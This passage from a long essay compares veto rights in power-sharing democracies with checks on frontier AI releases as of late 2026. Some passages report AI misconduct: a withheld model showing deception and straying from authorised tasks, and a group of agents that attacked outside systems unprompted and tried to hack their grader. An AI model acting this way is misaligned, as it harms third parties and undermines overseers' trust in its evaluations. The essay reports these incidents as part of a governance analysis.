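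This theory explains which proposals will fail, but not how often anyone will cast a veto. A and B may drop a proposal that C would refuse, or they may press ahead and make C refuse in public. In *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (2017), the political scientist Allison McCulloch notes that Sinn Féin and other parties brought five motions on same-sex marriage in the 2011–16 assembly, and that the DUP vetoed all of them. By the later motions the sponsors must have expected a veto, and may have thought that it would hurt the DUP politically. Some of Northern Ireland's vetoes therefore reflect the sponsors' tactics as well as the DUP's lack of restraint.

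The example also treats each decision separately, but Lijphart's argument about retaliation depends on the parties making a series of decisions. A might accept 0.4 on regional powers if C accepts A's position on schools. Tsebelis's theory shows how far apart the parties are on an issue, and Lijphart's helps explain why they might trade concessions across issues. Such trades are easier when each party cares most about a different issue.

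### What happens if nobody agrees

In most parliaments, the old law stays in force if members cannot agree on a new one. Tsebelis usually calls this the "status quo", but he notes that "default solution" would be more accurate, because a failure to agree sometimes changes the situation.

Suppose that regional powers are at 0.2 and will stay there without a new law. A has exactly what it wants and loses little by refusing every proposal, so B and C can get its consent only by offering it something on another matter. Now suppose instead that the law expires on 31 December, which would reduce regional powers to 0. All three members then prefer any level between 0 and 0.4 to having no law, so they can make a deal. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis calls a member who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer an "agenda setter". If C is the agenda setter, it can offer just under 0.4 and A will accept,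 whereas if A is the agenda setter, it can offer 0.2 and get exactly what it wants.

In European Union treaty negotiations, member states that are content with the existing rules have an advantage. Every member state must consent to a new treaty, and the old rules continue until they all do. Slapin (2011), in *Veto Power*, compared what each state wanted from the Treaty of Amsterdam, negotiated in the 1990s, with the final text. How close a state's preferences were to the existing rules explained the outcome better than the state's size did. The small Nordic countries, which were sceptical of further integration, got their way most often.

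Slapin's statistics cover only one treaty, but he found a similar pattern in later disputes over voting rules and the number of EU commissioners. In 2007, for example, Poland threatened to veto the Lisbon Treaty because new voting rules would weaken its position. Germany and the other large states wanted the treaty and agreed to wait ten years before the new rules took full effect.

If failing to agree hurts everyone, they all have a reason to agree, but whoever can bear the harm longest has an advantage. Turkish Cypriot members of parliament put more pressure on the government by refusing to renew expiring tax laws than they could have by rejecting a new tax. The two sides still did not reach a settlement, so the harm from failing to agree does not guarantee one.

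### Threatening to leave

A member who can end the arrangement by leaving has a second veto, as the largest parties at Stormont do. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* lists an earlier suspension from 2002 to 2007 along with the withdrawals of 2017 and 2022. In total, Northern Ireland has spent nearly ten years since 1998 without its own government. Belgium's alarm bell also depends on the threat of collapse. According to the same article, a cabinet that cannot find a solution acceptable to both language groups will almost certainly have to resign.

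But leaving works as a veto only if the others cannot carry on without the member who leaves. Slapin models a negotiation between a state that wants major change and a reluctant state, which he calls a laggard. Suppose the existing policy is 0.2 on a numerical scale, the laggard likes it, and being left out would hurt the laggard as much as a policy change of 0.3. If the other state can go ahead alone, the laggard will accept anything up to 0.5 to stay in. If the other state cannot, the laggard can veto any move away from 0.2. Slapin concludes that veto rights matter only when leaving and exclusion are not realistic options.

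Slapin illustrates this with two British prime ministers. In 1974, Harold Wilson threatened to take Britain out of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, unless it renegotiated Britain's terms of membership. A few years later, Margaret Thatcher threatened to block Community legislation and won a rebate of two-thirds on Britain's budget contribution. In his account, Britain's economy had by then become more closely tied to the continent, which made a threat to leave less believable and a threat to block more effective. Britain left the EU in 2020, and the other members carried on without it.

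Cyprus and Northern Ireland differ in the same way. Greek Cypriots kept running the state after Turkish Cypriots stopped taking part in 1963, so the Turkish Cypriots' absence did not work as a veto. In Northern Ireland, neither the largest unionist party nor the largest nationalist party can form an executive without the other bloc.

### Moderate leaders or moderating institutions?

Lijphart's evidence came from countries where leaders shared power and politics stayed calm. Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, questioned in *Political Accommodation and Consociational Democracy* (1975) whether power-sharing caused the calm. Perhaps moderate leaders, or voters who did not dislike one another very much, made both power-sharing and peace possible. In that case, a country without moderate leaders could copy the institutions without becoming any more moderate.

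Barry used the example of Switzerland, which he doubted was a consociation at all. Wikisum's *Andeweg*, a set of notes on Rudy Andeweg's review of the field, gives two of Barry's reasons. Swiss ministers did not see themselves or act as leaders of particular segments, and the Swiss settled many questions by simple majority in referendums. If Switzerland was stable without much consociation, it is not good evidence that consociation produces stability.

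Lijphart argued in his 1997 lecture that the leaders who set up power-sharing in the eleven countries he listed chose it because it was rational. Nearly all of them did so without knowing of the earlier examples, and he thought no shared culture of moderation could explain decisions made so far apart in time and place. He allowed that consensual institutions could result from a consensual culture, but thought they could also create one over time.

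This shows that leaders can adopt power-sharing without a moderate political culture, but not that power-sharing will then make politics moderate. Lijphart's eleven countries include Cyprus, where the system lasted about three years, Lebanon, which had a civil war from 1975 to 1990, and Czechoslovakia, which split at the end of 1992. Lijphart had accepted part of Barry's point. According to *Classical Consociational Theory and Recent Consociational Performance* (2019), his early theory held that success depended on leaders' willingness and ability to cooperate, and that a tradition of accommodation made it more likely.

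John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, who defend power-sharing, put more weight on outside pressure. In 1985 the Anglo-Irish Agreement gave the Irish government a consultative role in Northern Ireland, which unionists strongly opposed but could reduce by agreeing to share power with nationalists. On this account, the British and Irish governments made refusing to share power worse for unionists, which gave them a reason to compromise even if they were no more moderate than before. That weakens Barry's objection, but it also means that the veto did not lead them to negotiate.

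### Incentives to compromise

Donald Horowitz objects that power-sharing gives leaders too little reason to compromise. A party that gets all its votes from one community gains nothing by pleasing the other. A leader who makes concessions may lose votes to a rival in the same community who promises to make none. Political scientists call this competition "outbidding", and a veto gives politicians a very visible way to take part in it. Horowitz prefers electoral systems in which candidates need second-preference votes from other communities, so that moderation helps them win.

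Lijphart replied that parties want to hold office and that coalition members can stay in office only by compromising with their partners. He also doubted Horowitz's alternative. In a constituency where one group has a clear majority, minority voters may influence which of that group's candidates wins, but they are unlikely to elect one of their own.

McGarry and O'Leary argue that whether a veto steadies or paralyses a government depends on how the country chooses who shares power. As McCulloch explains, they distinguish "corporate" rules, which reserve places for named ethnic or religious groups, from "liberal" rules, which give places to whichever parties voters support. Liberal rules leave room for parties to change and for new ones to grow. O'Leary and two colleagues argued in 2009 that Northern Ireland's voters wanted a strong defender of their community in negotiations, but not necessarily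 one who would refuse every deal. The DUP and Sinn Féin both overtook more moderate rivals while softening some of their own positions.

The DUP had long refused to govern with Sinn Féin, but it had a strong interest in office and agreed to do so in 2007, which supports these replies. The withdrawals of 2017 and 2022 support Horowitz. Lijphart assumes that a party loses a great deal by leaving office, but at Stormont civil servants kept public services going and no other party could take the absent party's place. When a party loses so little by leaving, its desire for office may not outweigh its fear of losing voters to a harder-line rival.

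### Peace now, deadlock later

Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild argued in their 2005 book *Sustainable Peace* that power-sharing can help to end a civil war and then make the peace harder to keep. Armed groups may refuse to sign a settlement unless it gives them a veto. After the war, their leaders can use the same veto to demand concessions by threatening deadlock. McCulloch, summarising the argument, calls this "brinkmanship". Roeder and Rothchild preferred to limit what government decides and to divide the remaining decisions among separate bodies with different majorities, so that no single group could block them all.

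According to Wikisum's notes, Lijphart's greatest concern in 1977 was deadlock caused by mutual vetoes, but he expected power-sharing to preserve stability in the long run. He later found that "consensus" democracies did about as well as majoritarian ones on economic growth, inflation, unemployment and the control of violence. However, that comparison covered only stable democracies, and its consensus group included countries such as Sweden and Germany, which do not give ethnic or religious groups a mutual veto. It is therefore a weak answer to Roeder and Rothchild, though it is good evidence against the claim that coalitions govern badly.

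McGarry and O'Leary reply more directly in their work with Christopher McCrudden and Alex Schwartz. That work, which McCulloch cites, found that the Northern Ireland Assembly passed nearly as many laws as the Scottish Parliament. But this does not settle the question of brinkmanship, because the most damaging threats at Stormont were threats to leave. McGarry and O'Leary also argue that Northern Ireland would be less stable today without power-sharing.

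Bosnia and Lebanon are harder for the theory's supporters to defend. Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart, in *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, acknowledge that almost any article on power-sharing in Bosnia contains a "searing diagnosis" of a dysfunctional system, as do those on Lebanon. Levy and O'Flynn (2024) write that group vetoes have often led to severe deadlock. But countries usually adopt such vetoes after, or in fear of, serious conflict, so their governments would probably have struggled under other rules too. We therefore can't tell from this evidence how much of the deadlock the vetoes caused.

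### How the design matters

*We Forbid! The Mutual Veto and Power-Sharing Democracy* (Joanne McEvoy, 2013) compares vetoes by who holds them, which issues they cover and at what stage members can use them. It recommends that the parties agree in advance on a list of issues and put it into law. McEvoy's list includes symbols, language, culture, education, the budget and security.

McCulloch calls a veto "restrictive" if it applies only to a set list of issues. North Macedonia's, for example, covers matters such as language, education and municipal boundaries. A "permissive" veto, like Northern Ireland's, lets groups decide for themselves which issues are vital. Restrictive vetoes should reduce misuse, but the people who draw up a list cannot foresee every dispute. McCulloch's example is the A5, a road scheme in Northern Ireland that would improve the link between Derry and Dublin. A list would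 probably leave it out as infrastructure, although many people saw it as a matter of national identity.

McCulloch therefore prefers a permissive veto with a high threshold and a duty to give reasons. She found that about 70% of the subjects of petitions in 2011–16 would have qualified under a restrictive veto with a broad list of permitted subjects. Another 12% concerned equality issues such as same-sex marriage, and the remaining 18% included protecting MLAs from investigation. These figures count against the idea that most petitions were frivolous, but they classify petitions by subject, not motive. McCulloch found that MLAs rarely mentioned vital interests in the debates, so the 70% could include a petition against a schools bill that a party opposed because of its cost.

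Her figures also help to test whether the threshold matters. In the assembly's first term, when no party had the 30 members needed to petition alone, there were seven petitions in about three years. In 2007–11, when the DUP could petition alone, there were 33 petitions on 21 topics, or about five topics a year. In 2011–16 she counts 118 petitions, slightly more than The Detail found, but on only 33 topics, or between six and seven a year. Parties used the veto on at least twice as many topics a year once the DUP could petition alone. The threshold was probably one reason, but the DUP and Sinn Féin had also replaced more moderate parties as the largest in their blocs.

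The evidence on requiring reasons for a veto comes mainly from Bosnia. Between 1996 and 2013, the Constitutional Court ruled on nine claims that a measure harmed a people's vital interests and upheld four. McCulloch suggests that politicians use this vital-interest veto less than the entity vote partly because they have to justify it, though they may just be using the entity vote instead because it is easier.

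In Belgium, each language group runs its own education and cultural policy. Kelleher argues that this makes the groups much less dependent on vetoes, as Lijphart would expect. However, Belgium's long tradition of accommodation could explain the same result.

Strong vetoes may also not last if their holders disagree too often. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied veto institutions such as upper houses of parliament and found that governments were more likely to weaken or abolish the most restrictive ones unless the institutions' political make-up stayed close to that of the other decision-makers. A veto held by groups in a divided state may be harder to abolish, because those groups can veto its abolition.

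### Which factors have the best support?

- Strong support: the default outcome. A member who is content with no decision has less reason to compromise, as the EU treaty negotiations show.
- Strong support: what happens when a member leaves. A threat to leave can stop a government if the others cannot continue alone, as at Stormont, but it loses much of its force if they can.
- Moderate support: the distance between members. Tsebelis's reasoning is clear, but researchers seldom have good measurements of what each group wants.
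- Moderate support: whether one member can start a veto alone. The Northern Irish figures point this way, though other things changed at the same time.
- Limited support: autonomy, a list of vital issues and a duty to give reasons. Each has plausible examples, but none has a comparison that separates its effect from the country's politics.
- Weak support: fear of retaliation and the security that a veto provides. Both may encourage restraint, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

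## Who can stop the release of a frontier model today?

As of December 2026, no AI developer can block another developer's release, although developers have started to coordinate through public statements, an accord with the White House and plans for a joint standards body. The main checks are that a developer can hold back its own model, the US government can use export controls to cut off access to a model, and the European Commission can order a model off the EU market.

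| Actor | Legal basis | What it can block | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own developer | Control of its own product | Release and internal use | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026; Anthropic paused general releases |
| US Commerce Department | Export-control law | Access by foreign nationals | Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 and restored them on 1 July |
| US government reviewers | Voluntary framework under a June 2026 executive order | Nothing, though they can ask for changes | OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
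| European Commission | EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Availability of a model in the EU | No reported restriction or recall |
| Signatories of the White House Accord | Voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026 | Only their own models | None reported |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None yet; the founders hope to launch it by early 2027 | Undecided | None |
| A rival developer | None | Nothing | None |

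### The developer's own decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests showed it fell short of the company's safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided to withhold the model. There is no public sign that a government or a rival told it to do so.

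OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and in November it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision ended that model but seems to have delayed OpenAI's next flagship by only weeks.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The pause delayed some launches.

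We can learn little from decisions like these about how a mutual veto would work. A company that stops the release of its own model bears the loss itself and has no reason to expect a rival to block something in return. It may lose customers to that rival, but Lijphart's argument about retaliation does not cover that risk.

### The US government

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, noted that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by late June OpenAI, Google and others had submitted their latest models for review, and the White House was urging Meta to do the same. Stan (2026) reported in *US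 in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that in July the government was also negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a stricter order. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) summarised his proposal for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates research.

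Two days after that article, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power against Amodei's own company, ordering Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most recent frontier models. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the national security concerns behind the order "undefined". Anthropic withdrew both models, probably in part because a company with customers around the world cannot easily check every user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July.

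The order worked much like a suspensive veto, since it kept the models off the market for 19 days. Unlike Belgium's alarm bell, it had no fixed time limit, and Anthropic had no published test to pass. Export controls can in principle also restrict a developer's internal use of a model, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee counts as an export under US rules.

The power to impose export controls also affects the voluntary framework. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. Officials with this power may not need a formal licence requirement to get companies to comply, because a company that refuses a request has to consider what they might do next. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how far fear of an export order influenced OpenAI.

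### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

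The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold talks in which the provider offers commitments, and it can make those commitments binding. A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

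A developer does not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the release goes ahead unless the Commission acts. The Commission's power is limited to the EU market and largely excludes models that a company uses only internally. A recall would do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

The AI Act gives other companies a small formal role. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission that the model's provider has broken the rules. A rival developer might qualify if it built a product on the model, but the Commission would still decide whether to act.

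### Calls for a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. A day earlier OpenAI had published a report arguing that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier developers, proposed pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The letter does not bind any company, but Amodei adopted the phrase two months later.

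In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

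Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

Under Amodei's plan, evaluators from outside organisations, such as the safety non-profit METR, would first work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei conceded that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

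The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its promises, report incidents, and help judge whether its models are safe. Amodei did not propose letting them or rival companies stop a release.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Altman went further at the UN Security Council on 23 September, where he promised a slowdown at OpenAI and argued that frontier AI needs national and international standards, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). But he did not offer to let a rival decide when OpenAI could release a model. By contrast, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings about AI irresponsible, and Trump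 dismissed them as "hoaxes".

People who agree that AI development should slow down have not agreed on who should enforce a slowdown. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found various proposals but no clear rules.

Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, so the law would apply well before release. Amodei still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

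The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questioned Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate" and that the company also pushes its rivals to go faster by staying at the frontier.

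### Anthropic's unilateral limits

Alongside the November essay, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. The rule restricts only that internal use, so it would not stop Anthropic from releasing the model to customers during the waiting period.

Amodei himself had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days rather than 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the gap as a sign of the pressure that investors and competition put on AI companies. Amodei called the 14-day period an experiment and said it might grow longer.

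Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model.

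Amodei argued that "a six-week delay is very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay is a real disadvantage for a company that had sold shares to the public only weeks earlier. But Anthropic can lift the limits it has placed on itself, and those limits do not bind its competitors. The day before Amodei published the essay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

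### Pledges that depend on rivals

A company may be more willing to slow down if its competitors do too, or if one of them is already close to the goal. OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI suggested that the promise might typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

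OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave other companies no way to invoke the clause. If Anthropic had said it was close to the goal and asked OpenAI to stop, OpenAI could have replied that Anthropic was not close enough, or not safe enough.

Later safety policies instead allowed companies to relax their requirements in response to a rival's actions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic similarly said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead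 without equivalent ones and created a serious risk, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger.

These clauses have nearly the opposite effect of a release veto, because one company's careless release can give another a reason to be less careful. They also show why developers want joint rules, since a company that promises to hold back even if its competitors don't may lose its market without making the world much safer.

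### The coordinated pausing proposal

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed a set of tests, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, which would pause related work too. The developers would then study the danger, add safeguards and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds.

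Suppose a test shows that developer A's new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A stops work on that model and tells developers B and C, which stop training models likely to have the same ability. The three share what they learn about safeguards, and each resumes work once it can show that its own model is safe enough. The failed test starts the pause, so B does not need to object to A's model.

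Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or hire a common auditor and pause if any of their models failed its tests. A government could require the tests and pauses by law. Only the last version would stop a developer from leaving the scheme.

Coordinated pausing therefore differs from a mutual veto. In Lijphart's arrangement, a group's leaders decide whether a proposal threatens the group, whereas a failed test triggers a coordinated pause. That would make it harder to use a pause to retaliate, if everyone trusted the tests. But one company's failed test could hold up others that had done nothing wrong, so developers might have reason to argue over the pass mark. No group of developers is known to have adopted the full scheme.

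### The White House Accord

The broadest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers of control in the two-page document:

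- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
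- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model broke into an outside network and the company's monitoring missed it, the second team or the outside auditor might discover the failure. The board committee would then have to make sure the company dealt with it. The committee could presumably delay a release in the meantime, but the decision would still be the company's. No layer gives the other five signatories access to the model or a say in its release.

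The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The Dutch leaders Lijphart studied also consulted one another, but they expected to make concessions, which the Accord does not require. There appear to be no public reports of any such meeting between the companies.

The Accord creates no new legal duties, though it allows that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A signatory that ignored the Accord might damage its reputation or anger the White House, but the other signatories could not use the Accord to stop that company's next release.

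### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also want to create a permanent body to set safety standards. They were discussing it before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis. In July he had called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before their public release.

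Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are forming an AI safety group tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* put its launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight. The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, according to Stan.

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. The law generally requires firms that trade with the public to belong to it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An AI body without compulsory membership or government oversight would lack much of what makes FINRA effective, since a developer could leave. FINRA also does not let one brokerage veto another's business.

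The fullest public account of the plan is 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on The Information's reporting. According to 李, the body would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. It would also set the criteria for which models need evaluation.

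The planners had not agreed whether the body should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tests some models, but several members of the working group doubted it had enough resources. Candidates to lead the body reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

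Meta was not a founder of the standards body, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Reportedly, the body's first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though its standards could cover them once their models became capable enough. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere also objected, accusing the leading American companies of forming a "cartel".

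Zuckerberg may already have helped block a common rule. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private AI regulator, but the plan stalled after he and Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. Stan attributes the failure more generally to a lack of support inside the administration, so the two executives' opposition may not have been decisive.

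If it was, the episode was closer to a rule veto than a release veto. Zuckerberg and Huang had no formal right to block the order, and their opposition did not stop the release of any model. It helped preserve the existing arrangement, in which each developer decides when to release its models, subject to government intervention. Meta later signed the White House Accord, which is compatible with that arrangement because it relies on each company's own controls.

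By early December 2026 the founders had apparently not announced the Standards Authority's voting rules, membership terms or powers over releases. If changes to its safety tests needed every member's consent, each member would have a rule veto. Members would have release vetoes only if the body had the power to approve each model and one member's objection were enough to withhold approval. If members decided by majority vote, or independent staff decided, no company would have either veto.

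## Do AI developers resemble the groups in Lijphart's theory?

Lijphart listed conditions that improve power-sharing's chances of working, and frontier developers meet some of them: the developers are few, none dominates the rest, and many of their leaders know one another. But a developer's staff, customers and rank can change within months, while the groups he studied lasted for generations. A release veto would also let developers block one another's decisions on a matter that Lijphart might well have treated as each group's own affair.

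### The nine favourable conditions

Lijphart discussed these conditions in his 1977 book and revised them in *Power-Sharing in South Africa* (1985). The 1985 list has nine conditions. In 2002 Lijphart wrote that he had kept to that list ever since, though he said in a footnote that he was tempted to add a tenth condition, that no group claims special rights as a country's original people.

Knappskog (2001), in *Consociationalism*, prints Lijphart's 1977 and 1985 lists of favourable conditions side by side. The 1985 list divides the first condition of 1977, a multiple balance of power, into three: no segment has a majority, the segments are of similar size, and there are few of them. It drops two conditions about party systems. Outside threats, which Lijphart had discussed together with a country's small size, became a separate condition, as did social and economic equality. Knappskog's version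 of the 1977 list also includes cross-cutting cleavages, meaning divisions such as class that run across religious or language groups. Their inclusion seems to come from a misleading heading in the 1977 book. In *De pacificatietheorie en haar critici*, Lijphart (1987) explained that the text under that heading had argued that such divisions, with one exception, were not a favourable condition.

| Condition (1985) | Why it should help | Frontier developers in December 2026 |
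|---|---|---|
| No majority segment | A majority would rather rule alone | Met for now |
| Social and economic equality | Large gaps give groups more to fight over | Partly met |
| Few segments | Talks among many groups become too complex | Met, if only the leaders count |
| Segments of similar size | Power is balanced | Partly met |
| Small population | There are fewer and simpler decisions | Met, in that the industry's leadership is small |
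| Outside threat | A common danger unites the groups | Disputed |
| Overarching loyalty | It weakens loyalty to one's own group | Weak |
| Geographical concentration | Each group can govern its own territory | Not met; they sell in the same markets |
| Tradition of compromise | Leaders are used to making concessions | Weak and recent |

Of the nine conditions that favour power-sharing, Lijphart gave most weight to the absence of a solid majority and to equality among the groups. He blamed the failure of power-sharing in Cyprus mainly on the presence of a solid majority. In *The Puzzle of Indian Democracy* (1996), he applied all nine conditions to India, which did well on seven and badly only on its number of groups and its huge population.

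Lijphart's list of favourable conditions is among the most contested parts of his theory, according to Matthijs Bogaards's 1998 review, *The favourable factors for consociational democracy*. Bogaards saw a trade-off between prediction and advice. If the conditions largely determine what happens, the theory can predict which countries will succeed but has little to offer those that lack the conditions. The theory is more useful as advice, and less useful for prediction, if leaders can succeed without them.

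Lijphart leaned towards treating his theory as advice. He held that the conditions favouring power-sharing were neither necessary nor sufficient, and that it could succeed even where most or all of them were missing. The political scientist Adriano Pappalardo had objected that a real condition must be present in every successful case. Lijphart answered that a condition can make success more likely without being present every time, just as young people vote less than older people even though some young people vote and some older people don't.

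That is a fair defence of probabilistic claims in general, but it does not show that these nine conditions predict much. Knappskog points out that Belgium, which Lijphart considered a model consociation, scored no better on the 1985 list than South Africa. A total score for AI developers would therefore prove little. It is more useful to ask whether the reason behind each condition also applies to companies.

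### Few members and no majority

According to Knappskog's summary, Lijphart considers three or four segments the best number for power-sharing. The three founders of the planned standards authority fit that range well, and adding xAI makes four. The White House Accord has six signatories, although one, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. A body that also included the leading Chinese developers would be larger still.

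Lijphart thought that leaders in small countries compromise more easily because they know one another personally. The leaders of frontier AI are also a small circle. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026.

No developer has close to a majority. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and a month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Developers rank differently by capability. Artificial Analysis, which compares models by benchmark scores, placed an OpenAI model second in November 2026. The same month, Elon Musk conceded that xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's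 Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK.

The companies are less equal financially. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Google can pay for its models out of advertising profits, and xAI has had SpaceX's backing since February. A veto that held back each company's best model for six months would probably hurt OpenAI more than Google, giving Google a stronger negotiating position.

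The balance may not last either. If AI that helps build its successors lets one developer pull far ahead, that developer will need the others' consent much less. Its position would be rather like that of the Greek Cypriots, who could run the state alone and came to see the Turkish Cypriots' veto as an obstacle.

### Outside threats, loyalty and compromise

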